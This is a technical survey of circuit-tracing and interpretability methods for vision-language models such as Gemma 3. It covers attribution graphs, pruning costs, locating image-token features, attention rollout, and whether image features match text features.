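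The formula does not cover TopK, which sets a feature with a positive pre-activation to zero if 48 others at the same token have larger pre-activations. The incoming edges account for the feature's own pre-activation but not for those of the other features.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The target is a feature for "red" at the last position of the question about the mug. Four sources contribute to it, and the biases are zero. Each of the two image features reaches the target by only one path, through one attention head, so its edge weight is the product of three numbers. The "direction match" is how well the vector the head copies from the source matches the target's encoder vector.

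| Source | Activation | Attention weight | Direction match | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image-token feature | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second image-token feature | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Text source, the word "colour" | | | | 0.4 |
| Error node | | | | −0.1 |
| Pre-activation of "red" | | | | 1.2 |

The second image token receives twice as much attention as the first but contributes half as much, because its feature is only a quarter as active. Ranking the two tokens by attention weight instead of contribution would reverse their order.

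Without the error node, the edges would add up to 1.3, so the graph would overstate the target's pre-activation. If the target also had a bias of −0.2, its pre-activation would be 1.0, but all four edges would stay the same.

In the real model, each edge is a sum over paths through many heads and layers, so an edge close to zero can result from two large effects of opposite sign cancelling out.

### What frozen attention leaves out

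Freezing attention makes the edges exact, but it relies on the assumption that the interesting part of the computation is not in how the model sets its attention weights. In the example above, the graph takes the weights 0.3 and 0.6 as given, so it doesn't show why the model attended to those image tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues show how much a graph can miss when attention is frozen. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three lettered options. The model correctly chose B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks tokens following "(b)", which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers found other features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features mattered. The model probably used them to direct its attention, which a graph with frozen attention cannot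 show. The researchers report many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

Questions about pictures may be especially prone to this problem. To answer a question about the mug rather than the table, the model has to select a few relevant tokens from 256, which it does through attention. A graph of the answer could correctly show "red" features at the mug's position contributing to the output but omit the step that distinguished the mug from a red book beside it.

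The edges are also valid only for the attention patterns of the original run. In the real model, changing a feature on an image token can change where later layers attend, so removing the source of a 0.6 edge may not lower the target by 0.6.

### Where the graph starts

For a text prompt, the graph starts from word embeddings. An image adds 256 input nodes that hold the adapter's outputs. Attribution is calculated for these nodes in the same way as for any other embedding, but the graph starts at the adapter's outputs, so it doesn't show any of the encoder's processing.

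Yang and colleagues traced a case in which Gemma 3 counted five fingers on a six-fingered hand, and found no feature for "six" in the graph. They could not tell whether the encoder had failed to represent the extra finger clearly enough or the language model had ignored it, because either fault could leave that feature out of the graph.

Each image also adds many error nodes, one for each layer and position, so 256 image tokens and 34 layers give 8,704. Yang and colleagues do not report what share of the influence in their graphs came from errors, though this share would be one of the most useful figures to publish for an image prompt.

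### Edges that run backwards

For text models, Ameisen and colleagues define a target's sources as nodes in earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions. The position condition does not hold for Gemma 3's image tokens, which attend to one another in both directions. So a feature at the 200th image token, near the bottom of the picture, can contribute to a feature at the 15th, near the top.

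The pruning calculation requires an acyclic graph, and these backward edges do not create loops because every edge goes from the output of one layer's MLP to the input of a later layer's MLP. The feature at the 15th token may affect the 200th token again, but only in a still later layer, where the graph has different nodes.

Yang and colleagues say they adapted their graphs to this two-way attention but give no details. The edge formula should not need changing, since the frozen attention weights already record which positions attended to which. The original run, however, must use two-way attention for image tokens. If the software applied the usual text rule to them, it would trace a different computation from the one Gemma 3 performs.

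Some other attribution methods have the one-way rule built in. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a method for image-reading models that scores how much each token contributes to later tokens, but not to earlier ones. Applied to Gemma 3, this method would leave out half of the possible links between different image tokens.

Text tokens still follow the one-way rule. If the picture comes before the question, the image tokens cannot receive information from the question, so the same features are active on them whatever the user asks. Graphs for two questions about the same photograph can differ only in which of those features the text tokens draw on and in what the model does with the information afterwards. Researchers could use this to check a circuit by asking about the mug's colour, then its shape, and comparing which image features survive pruning.

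### Pruning and its cost

Pruning ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, then rescale the edges so that those entering each target sum to 1. In the mug example, the absolute values sum to 1.4, so the first image feature receives 43% of the credit for "red", the text source 29%, the second image feature 21% and the error node 7%.

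If $\tilde{A}$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, then $\tilde{A}^2$ gives the influence through chains of two edges, $\tilde{A}^3$ through chains of three, and so on. The total is

$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\tilde{A})^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because the graph has no loops. In Gemma 3 4B, the longest possible chain has 35 edges, from an input through one feature in each of the 34 layers to an output token. A node's score is its total influence on the candidate output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

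The software keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. If the four sources of "red" were the whole graph, the first three would account for more than 80%, so the software would remove the error node. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary.

They did test the influence scores on text. They removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but many individual scores could still be wrong. Yang and colleagues report no such correlation for prompts with pictures.

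Yang and colleagues used the same thresholds, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. They allowed at most 7,500 feature nodes and up to 10 output tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability. Hanna and Ameisen used the same limits for text.

The limit of 7,500 features is much more restrictive for a picture than for a short text prompt. With 48 active features per token in each of 34 layers, the 256 image tokens can have up to 417,792 active features, compared with 16,320 for a text prompt of ten tokens. The limit covers almost half of the features in the text prompt and less than 2% of those in the picture. After pruning, Yang and colleagues' graphs usually contain fewer than 2,000 features.

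Most active features probably have little effect on any given answer, so a small share of them may be enough. But the ranking considers each node separately, and a feature for red surfaces may have a node at every image token that the mug covers, each with a small share of the influence. Pruning could remove most of these copies even if they matter a lot together, while a feature that appears only once, on a text token, is kept. Adding up the copies' influence before ranking would avoid this bias.

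Computing one graph for a simple question about a picture took Yang and colleagues 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU. Hanna and Ameisen needed between a few seconds and a minute or two for text prompts, even on a model with 14 billion parameters, more than three times the size of Gemma 3 4B. They do not name their hardware, so the comparison is rough. The longer prompt probably explains most of the difference, because each backward pass has to cover more than 256 positions instead of a dozen or so, and the software must compute an edge from every active feature to each target.

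Without a limit on the number of targets, memory would also be a problem. A full table of edges between 417,792 features would have about 175 billion entries and need about 350 gigabytes in bfloat16, several times the memory of an H100. With 7,500 targets, the table needs only about 6 gigabytes. A second image or extra crops would make it larger.

Damianos and colleagues also traced Gemma 3 4B but do not report their node limits, thresholds or running times. Readers therefore cannot tell whether differences between their graphs and those of Yang and colleagues come from the transcoders or the pruning.

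### The circuit-tracer library

Yang and colleagues built their tracing software by extending *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present as a single tool for finding, displaying and testing circuits. A user loads a model and its transcoders, enters a prompt and receives the table of edges. The library then prunes the graph and opens it in a browser, where the user can inspect and label features and group similar ones.

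The library also supports interventions. The user specifies a layer, position, feature and new value, and the library returns the model's changed output. Hanna and colleagues demonstrated this by repeating the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. After they reversed the "Texas" features and amplified the "California" ones, the most likely answer was "Sacramento", at 30%. The same command would in principle work on an image, but the user would have to know which of the 256 positions to change.

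The library saves memory by loading the transcoders' decoders from disk only when they are needed. It is designed for models that fit on a single GPU. Hanna and colleagues warn that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input, which slows attribution and can make the table of edges too large, so they added the limit on feature nodes.

Yang and colleagues' limits and thresholds are the defaults listed on the *circuit-tracer* library's PyPI page. They seem to have carried these values over from text, and do not report trying others on images.

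The documented input is a text prompt. To trace a picture, the software also has to run the encoder and adapter, use their 256 outputs as input nodes and apply two-way attention to them. Yang and colleagues built these additions on TransformerLens, a library for recording and changing a model's internal activations, using a version that earlier work had extended to image models. They also stored the picture and the index of each image token that activated a feature, so that analysts could look up what the feature responded to.

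Some of this would be easier today. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced that circuit-tracer now supports any Transformer model. Another Neuronpedia (2026) update reports support for TopK transcoders, the type that Yang and colleagues trained, and a separate tool that also traces attention. For Gemma 3, however, the library's PyPI page directs users to run it through a package called NNSight, an option the page describes as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. This could be an obstacle when a picture already takes 20 minutes.

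### Extending the graph into the encoder

To find out what the encoder did with the sixth finger, researchers would have to extend the graph back through the encoder. The same method could work there, since the encoder is also made of attention and MLP layers. They would need to train a transcoder for each of its 27 layers and freeze its attention and normalisation as well.

The adapter is the easy part. With its normalisation frozen, everything Gemma 3's adapter does is linear, so it needs no transcoder. An edge from a feature $s$ in the encoder to a feature $t$ in the language model would be

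$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J_{\text{encoder}}\, P\, J_{\text{language}}\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)},$$

where $P$ is the frozen adapter and each $J$ covers the part of the path inside one network. LLaVA-1.5's two-layer adapter would be harder, because it contains a nonlinear function and would need a transcoder of its own.

The attribution graph's input nodes would be the picture's 4,096 patches, taken before any attention layer has mixed information between them. An analyst could look at each patch, so these nodes would be almost as easy to identify as words.

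Size is the main difficulty. With 48 active features per patch in each layer, as in Yang and colleagues' transcoders, the encoder would have about 5.3 million active features per picture, nearly 13 times as many as the image tokens have in the language model. An encoder may also need more active features per patch. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained transcoders for all 12 layers of a CLIP encoder and allowed 1,024 active features per token. About 95% of their 589,824 features stay inactive on any one image, which leaves about 30,000 active. At the same density per token, Gemma 3's encoder would have more than 110 million active features per picture, counting each patch separately.

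How well transcoders can reproduce an encoder is also uncertain. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replacing the MLPs in every layer of CLIP with per-layer transcoders lowered its classification accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.4% to 70.1%. Accuracy did not fall when the transcoders replaced the MLPs only at CLIP's summary token, which collects information about the whole picture. Gemma 3's language model receives the patches, so the drop in accuracy is the relevant result.

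Smaller patches made the task easier. With cross-layer transcoders, CLIP lost 11.5 percentage points on the same test with 32-pixel patches, but only 3.4 with 16-pixel patches. Gemma 3's patches are smaller still, which is encouraging, but its encoder has more than twice as many layers in which errors can build up. In an attribution graph, these errors would appear as influence from error nodes, and the path would end at those nodes instead of at the adapter.

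*DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoder circuit tracing to FLUX, an image-generation model with separate MLPs for image and text tokens in some of its layers. It trained transcoders for each kind of token at three of these layers and compared them with SAEs. With the same number of active features, the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs about as accurately as the SAEs or slightly more so.

A less compute-intensive first step for Gemma 3 would be to trace only the last few layers of the encoder. In the CLIP experiment, replacing the last five of the 12 layers with per-layer transcoders at every token left accuracy on ImageNet-100 almost unchanged, at 80.0%. The Gemma 3 graph would begin a few layers before the adapter and show how the encoder assembled its final vectors. Its input nodes would still be mixtures of many patches, so the graph could not show a detail that the encoder had lost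 in its early layers.

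## Finding what a feature on an image token responds to

An attribution graph identifies each feature only by its layer and a number, so it explains little until someone works out what its features respond to. With text, analysts such as Hanna and Ameisen can usually label a feature from the words that activate it and the vocabulary items whose scores it raises. If a feature fires on "Houston" and "Dallas" and raises the score of "Texas", most people would label it the same way.

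When a feature fires on an image token, the analyst has no word to read. The list of vocabulary items is still available, because a feature's decoder vector is the same at every position, but it is a weaker clue. Gemma 3 predicts its answer from the last position in the prompt, so a feature on an image token can affect the answer only after attention has carried its output to the text. To label the feature, the analyst has to find what activated it in the picture (or, in a speech model, the recording).

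### From a token's index to a region

Gemma 3's 256 image tokens form a 16×16 grid over the resized picture, and each covers a square of 56×56 pixels. If we number them from 0, row by row from the top left, token $k$ lies at

$$\text{row} = \lfloor k/16 \rfloor, \qquad \text{column} = k \bmod 16.$$

Suppose a feature fires most strongly at position 105 of a prompt. The analyst first has to subtract the number of tokens before the image tokens. According to MaxText, these include any earlier text, a line break and the start-of-image marker. If the first image token is at position 5, the feature fired on image token 100, counting from 0. With 16 tokens per row, 100 = 6 × 16 + 4, so this token is in row 6 and column 4, also counting from 0. Its square runs from pixel 224 to 279 across and from 336 to 391 down.

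These are coordinates in the resized picture. If the original photograph was 1,792 pixels wide and 1,344 high, resizing halved its width and cut its height by a third. The square therefore corresponds to a rectangle 112 pixels wide and 84 high in the original, starting 448 pixels from the left edge and 504 from the top.

The calculation is this simple only when the optional Pan & Scan procedure is off. When it is on, the prompt contains several grids of 256 tokens, and the analyst also needs to know which crop each grid shows. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists settings that affect the number of crops, such as the minimum crop size.

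### Why the region can mislead

An image token starts with information from one square of the image, but the encoder and then the language model mix in information from the rest. A feature in layer 20 might therefore fire on the token for a patch of sky because of a bird elsewhere in the image.

The square is especially misleading for outlier tokens, the unusually large vectors that vision networks produce at background patches. These tokens carry little information about their own patch and a lot about the whole image. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested whether a patch's content determines if it becomes an outlier. The researchers cropped each picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch in each direction, and compared only the patches that appeared in both crops. These patches had identical pixels, yet the outliers moved unpredictably. In one version of CLIP, the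 attention on outliers in one crop had to be moved an average of 5.4 patch widths to match the other crop, compared with 2.5 for the attention on other patches.

Ro and colleagues used the same shift to score individual SAE features. A feature gets a low score if it keeps firing on the same content after the shift, which suggests that it responds to something local. A high score means its activations don't stay with the content, so it probably depends on the wider scene. The same check would work on Gemma 3, by shifting the photograph 56 pixels and seeing whether the feature follows the object to the next token. If it doesn't, the token's square of the image is a poor guide to what the feature responds to. Neither group that trained transcoders on Gemma 3's image tokens reports such a test.

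*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often the square contains the right object. The researchers built LLaVA-style models from three encoders and trained the adapters so that SAEs made for text could also interpret the image tokens. The SAEs' features already had written labels, so the researchers could compare each label with where the feature fired.

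The researchers used 380 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. For each photograph and layer, they took the three features with the highest activations and recorded the token where each one peaked. A language model then discarded every feature whose label did not match an object that was visible in the photograph and could be located. This removed irrelevant labels and broad ones, such as "building structure and layout". The score is the share of the remaining features whose peak token fell inside the matching object's box.

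| Encoder | With Gemma-2-2B | With Gemma-2-9B | With LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

All three encoders divide a picture into 256 patches of the same size, so the grid does not explain the differences. Kravets and colleagues attribute them to training. CLIP is trained to match whole pictures with captions, which does little to keep each patch's content in place, whereas DINOv2 and I-JEPA are trained on pictures alone. The strongest activations also fell on fewer distinct tokens in CLIP, about five per image across all layers, compared with eight for I-JEPA and nine for DINOv2. This would fit with a few outlier tokens carrying most of the information about the scene.

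But the encoder can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's score tripled when the researchers replaced the 2-billion-parameter language model with the 9-billion one. They also don't report how often a random token would land in the right box. If the objects cover a fifth of the picture on average, a random token would score 0.2, and CLIP's 0.201 would mean that we can't learn anything about the object from the location of the peak.

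Kravets and colleagues did not test SigLIP, Gemma 3's encoder. Like CLIP, SigLIP learns from captions, which is a reason for concern. Gemma 3 processes images at a much higher resolution, averages 16 patches into each token and uses a language model pretrained with images, and any of these could change the score. Until someone runs the test on Gemma 3, an analyst should treat the square as a first guess.

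### Attention rollout

Yang and colleagues tried to improve on that guess by estimating which parts of the picture contributed to each token. They used attention rollout, a technique that *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced for text. Each row of an attention matrix lists how strongly one token attends to each of the others. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives an estimate of how much each starting token contributed to each final one.

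Yang and colleagues apply the technique to Gemma 3's encoder in five steps:

1. Take the attention matrices from the last $K$ layers of the encoder.
2. In each layer, keep only the most focused heads, those whose attention has the lowest average entropy, and average their matrices.
3. Add the identity matrix and rescale each row to sum to 1. This accounts for what each token keeps in its residual stream. Call the result $\tilde{A}^{(\ell)}$.
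4. Multiply the results for the $K$ layers.
5. Pool the patches into blocks, enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and display each token's row as a greyscale heat map.

They write the product in step 4 as

$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L-K+1)}\,\tilde{A}^{(L-K+2)}\cdots\tilde{A}^{(L)},$$

where $L$ is the last layer. They don't give values for $K$ or for the share of heads they keep.

The order of this product looks wrong, since Abnar and Zuidema put later layers on the left. Suppose that in the first of two layers, patch 2 attends only to patch 3, and in the second, patch 1 attends only to patch 2. In each layer, the other two patches attend only to themselves. After the identity is added, half of patch 1's content comes from itself and half from patch 2, which by then has half of its content from patch 3. With the later layer on the left, the first row of $R$ is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is correct.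 With Yang and colleagues' order it is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so patch 3 gets no weight. This may be only a misprint, but if their code uses the same order, the heat maps highlight the wrong places.

Even in the right order, rollout is a rough approximation. It records where attention went but not what it carried, since it leaves out the matrices that determine what each head copies, as well as the normalisation and the MLPs. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, also show how the maps can lose their detail. They measure how different the rows of $R$ are with

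$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|.$$

When $\kappa$ is close to 0, all the rows are nearly the same, so every token would get almost the same heat map. In their models, which predicted people's age from blood and other health measurements, $\kappa$ fell as they multiplied more layers together, and the same may happen in an image encoder. Using only the last few layers should help keep the rows distinct, but then the map starts from patches that earlier layers have already mixed. Computing $\kappa$ for Gemma 3's encoder would be an easy way to find out how serious this problem is.

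Abnar and Zuidema's own results were uneven. In a small model trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, they compared rollout and raw attention with the effect of blanking out each word. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. In a sentiment classifier, they compared both with a gradient-based measure of importance instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09.

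Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their maps can be hard to read and sometimes miss the relevant region. Each map also depends only on the token, so if one feature responds to the red of a mug and another to its handle, and both fire on the same token, they get the same heat map. Covering parts of the picture and measuring how much each feature's activation drops would give a separate map for each feature, but would require many more runs of the model.

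### More pictures, and what they cost

The alternative is to compare many pictures that activate the same feature and look for what they share. Yang and colleagues searched 28,000 pictures (18,000 from ImageNet and 10,000 from the Cauldron collection) and about 20 million tokens of text. When this wasn't enough, they added 20 to 100 pictures from the internet related to the one they were tracing. For the sea otter caption, adding 30 pictures of sea otters made the features much easier to interpret.

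These pictures help because image tokens provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Yang and colleagues point out that a paragraph of a few hundred words can provide hundreds of useful examples, since each word has its own context. A photograph of a red mug might activate a feature on 40 tokens, but all 40 show the same mug. From these tokens, the analyst can't tell whether the feature responds to red things, mugs, shiny surfaces or the kitchen in the background. The analyst could separate the first two possibilities with six words of text, "a red book" and "a white mug", but would need two more photographs, or 512 more tokens, to do the same with images.

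For the same reason, if a set contains only sea otters, a feature that fires on all 30 pictures could be responding to sea otters, wet fur or any animal floating in water. Pictures of seals and wet dogs would help rule out the alternatives. It would also help to hold back some pictures while writing the label, then check whether the label predicts where the feature fires on them. Yang and colleagues report no such check, and say that the amount of human work involved makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

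Collecting the activations for one graph with about 1,000 features took around 20 hours on an H100 GPU, 60 times as long as computing the graph itself. The additional pictures and the heat maps added almost nothing to this time. The heat maps are the same for every feature, and the team computed them for all 28,000 pictures in about two hours, though they fill 2 terabytes.

Tools for text models usually calculate activations for every feature in the dictionary in advance, so that anyone can look one up. Yang and colleagues do this only for the features in a given graph. If each of the 34 layers has 163,840 features, as seems likely, the full set would take about 110,000 GPU hours at the same rate. Processing many features in one pass should take fewer GPU hours, since the model needs to run on each picture only once. People would still have to label the features, and Yang and colleagues consider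 current methods for automating this too expensive.

### Does a feature stand for one thing?

Labelling a feature is only worthwhile if it has one meaning. Damianos and colleagues tested whether their transcoder features did by counting how many different tokens each one fired on in 10,000 Flickr30K samples, which contained 2,413 different tokens.

| Different tokens a feature fired on | Share of features | Number of features |
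|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 2–20 | 36.4% | 14,903 |
| 21–100 | 51.4% | 21,045 |
| 101–500 | 9.2% | 3,762 |
| 501–2,412 | 2.9% | 1,201 |
| All 2,413 | 0.1% | 45 |

Only 4 of the 40,960 features fired on a single token. Damianos and colleagues call these four monosemantic, meaning each stands for one concept, and conclude that the rest are not.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a concept rarely corresponds to a single token. A monosemantic feature for "animal" should fire on "dog", "dogs", "puppy", "horse" and dozens of other words, which would put it among the 51.4% of features that fired on 21 to 100 tokens. It may also fire on "runs" in "the dog runs", because attention has already moved information about the dog to that token. Conversely, a feature that fires only on "bat" would pass as monosemantic even if it responded to both the animal and the sports equipment.

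The 45 features in the table that fired on every token are some cause for concern, because they can hardly represent anything specific. Some of the 1,201 features in the row above may be hardly more specific. For the other 97%, we can learn almost nothing from the count without a list of the words.

The table also seems to leave out image tokens. Damianos and colleagues compare tokens that occur fewer than 20 times with more frequent ones, which makes sense for words but not for image vectors, because these almost never repeat exactly. The 2,413 tokens are probably words from the text that accompanied the pictures. If so, the table doesn't show how clean the features are on image tokens.

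A better measure would ask whether the things that activate a feature resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do this for features in image encoders. Their score is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m},$$

where $a_n$ is the feature's activation on picture $n$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of pictures $n$ and $m$ according to a separate vision network. Pairs that both activate the feature strongly count most. The researchers then showed people the top pictures for two features and asked which set was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was only 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, close to guessing, but reached 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

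This measure would score an "animal" feature below a "parrot" feature but well above one that fires on both telephones and rulers. It still favours things that look alike, so a "danger" feature could score badly even if it were perfectly consistent. Applying the measure to Gemma 3 would also be difficult because Pach and colleagues compare whole pictures, whereas a transcoder feature may respond to a small detail in one corner. Cropping the pictures around the active token would help only if the crop contains that detail.

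## Whether image features match text features

Labelling the features on image tokens would be much easier if the model used the same features for text, because the labels from text would carry over. Several groups have looked for such a match, but they define it differently. For a photograph of a dog, a match could mean that a dictionary learned from text can reconstruct the vectors at the image tokens. It could also mean that the feature that fires on the word "dog" fires on the photograph, or that turning that feature down on the image tokens stops the model from mentioning a dog.

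A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. With enough active features, a text dictionary can reconstruct a photograph's vectors from unrelated features, such as those for cookery and football. A "dog" feature can also fire on the photograph in a layer where the model no longer uses the image tokens, so turning it down would have no effect. A good reconstruction is therefore not enough to justify putting a text label on an image feature, because the label assumes that the feature fires for the same thing in images and text. Claiming that the feature produced the answer also requires showing that changing the feature changes the answer. Even then, the model might process images and text through different circuits that share only some features.

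### Text dictionaries on image tokens

The cleanest test uses a language model that has never been trained on images. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a CLIP encoder to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a text model with 26 layers. They froze both networks and trained only the adapter between them, a single matrix, on the LLaVA-1.5 data. The language model therefore had only the features it had learned from text, and the SAEs in Gemma Scope, which Google had already released for Gemma 2, could still be used to interpret them. Google trained these SAEs on the base version of the model, not the chat version, but this small mismatch affects text tokens as well as image tokens.

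At each layer $l$, the researchers passed the vectors of all $N = 256$ image tokens through the SAE and measured the average error and the share of the dictionary that was active:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert V_l^i - \text{SAE}_l(V_l^i)\rVert_2^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{d_{\text{SAE}}}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_l(V_l^i)\rVert_0\right).$$

Here $V_l^i$ is the residual stream at image token $i$, $z_l$ gives the SAE's feature activations, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero ones, and $d_{\text{SAE}}$ is the number of features in the dictionary. Venhoff and colleagues call $S_l$ sparsity, although a higher value means more features are active. The two measures are best interpreted together, because an SAE can often reduce its error by using more features.

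Their last measure tests whether the active features have the right meaning. Gemma Scope's features already have written labels based on text. The researchers discarded features that fired on more than 5% of their images, or on more than 0.5% of the text behind the labels. They then took the three strongest remaining features across all the image tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three labels strongly matched something in the image. They did this for 1,000 examples and measured error and sparsity on 5,000.

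As a baseline, they wrote a text-only version of each example, which stated the answer in words and then asked the question. They needed a baseline because $E_l$, unlike FVU, isn't divided by the variance. Residual stream vectors usually grow with depth, so a raw error at layer 5 can't be compared directly with one at layer 18. Measuring image tokens against text tokens at the same layer avoids this problem.

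All three measures converged around layer 18. Before that, the text dictionary reconstructed the image tokens poorly, and its labels seldom matched the image. The image tokens came right after the start-of-sequence token and before the question, so they couldn't have picked up any words from the question. Their shift toward text features therefore came from the image and the model's own layers.

Venhoff and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the model has fully mapped the picture onto language features by this depth. They counted a match if just one of three labels fit, and they don't report how often labels from an unrelated picture would pass. Their model was also rather weak, answering 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a test of reasoning about photographs, compared with 62.0% for the larger LLaVA-1.5. Some of the early mismatch may be due to the adapter conveying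 pictures badly.

Kravets and colleagues found the same late convergence when they attached image encoders to the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but not with LLaMA-3.1-8B. In LLaMA, the image tokens activated too many features and had high errors at every layer, and the share of pictures with a fitting label stayed low throughout. They attribute this to LLaMA's internal representations, but the SAEs for LLaMA came from a different project, Llama Scope, so the SAEs could also explain the difference.

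In another test, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues took SAEs trained without pictures for the original Gemma 2B and applied them to LLaVA-Gemma, a model that Intel built from Gemma 2B and trained to read images. They describe their write-up as work in progress. They used 100 pictures from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, removed features that fired on more than 1,000 pictures, and listed the remaining features that fired most often for each class. The top features for two of the classes were as follows.

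| Layer | Dolphin | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30 of 100 pictures) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | A book title, *The Blue Zones* (25) | Weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The features become more relevant and more consistent with depth. At layer 12, the second-ranked feature for clouds, active on 89 pictures, is labelled as a feature for cloud computing. Photographs of the sky have nothing to do with data centres, so this feature probably responds to the word "cloud" in general, and its label describes only the sense that was common in the text. If so, the model represents the pictures partly through a feature for the word. A consistent feature isn't always relevant, though. At layer 10, one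 feature that fired on 62 of the 100 skyscraper pictures has a label about character names in stories.

Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise the class of a picture from these features. It did nearly as well as the vision encoder, which scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because a classifier can use a feature even if the feature's label doesn't fit the picture. A cookery feature that fired reliably and only on dolphins would help it identify dolphins just as well as an ocean feature would. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report a similar test on PaliGemma 2, with pictures of flowers and Indian food as well as CIFAR-100. They call the results promising but preliminary.

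### Dictionaries learned from pictures and text

A text dictionary can only contain features that were useful for text. *Line of Sight* avoided this limit by training SAEs on both image and text tokens in LLaVA-NeXT, whose language model is a 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. It trained one SAE for each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, each on 1.5 billion tokens from 1.2 million captioned images. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, of which only five were active on an average token.

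People then judged a sample of the features, apparently 25 from each layer. For each feature, a rater separately examined and described the images and the text that activated it. The feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose with depth. A sample of 25 gives a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so differences between neighbouring layers mean little. The raters found the same rise among the model's individual neurons, which don't depend on SAE training, so the trend is less likely to be a product of the SAEs.

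The captions may have inflated the number of shared features. In LLaVA-style training data, the caption usually follows the image, so its tokens can attend to the image tokens. A feature for boots might then fire on the text partly because attention copied information from the image. Showing the image and the text in separate prompts would rule this out.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used separate prompts for LLaVA-1.5. For example, they asked the model to define a clock without showing it a picture, then showed it a photograph of one and asked for a description without naming the object. The strongest 1% of features overlapped for nearly all the classes they examined. However, they took the features for the photograph from the model's written description, not from the image tokens. Both sets of features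 therefore come from text about clocks, so we would expect them to overlap even if the image tokens used entirely different features. Olson and colleagues describe the finding as qualitative and in need of further validation.

*SAE-V* (2025) likewise trains a single SAE on the hidden states of a multimodal model, with an L1 penalty to keep the features sparse. Because the whole sequence shares one dictionary, an image token and a word can activate the same feature, but the training objective does not directly reward this.

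A dictionary learned from both kinds of data may split a concept into separate image and text features even when the model shares that concept across both. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes this problem in SAEs for CLIP and SigLIP. CLIP and SigLIP learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors, yet most features in ordinary SAEs for these models correspond to only one modality.

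A simple example shows how sparsity could cause this. Suppose the vectors for a photograph of a dog and for the word "dog" are

$$x_{\text{image}} = d + m_{\text{image}}, \qquad x_{\text{text}} = d + m_{\text{text}},$$

where $d$ stands for dogs in general and each $m$ is an offset common to all tokens of that kind. With 10,000 such concepts, an SAE could learn 10,000 shared features and two offsets, and would need two active features per token. Or it could learn 20,000 separate features, such as "dog in a picture" and "dog in text", and would need only one. An SAE with enough room may therefore prefer the separate features, because they are sparser. An analyst would find no shared "dog" feature, although the model uses the same direction $d$ in both cases.

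Yang and colleagues used transcoders trained on both modalities, so the same caution applies to their results. In Gemma 3 4B, they saw features that combine visual and semantic concepts only from about layer 20 of 34. Earlier features were mostly specific to one modality. Even in high layers, some features tracked appearance more than category, responding to sea otters, seals and beavers. These observations come from people reading attribution graphs, and Yang and colleagues didn't count the shared features at each layer. The early layers also had the most dead features, so the transcoders may have missed some shared features there.

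| | Model | Sign of a match | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B with CLIP | Text SAEs rebuild image tokens and their labels fit | Around layer 18 of 26 |
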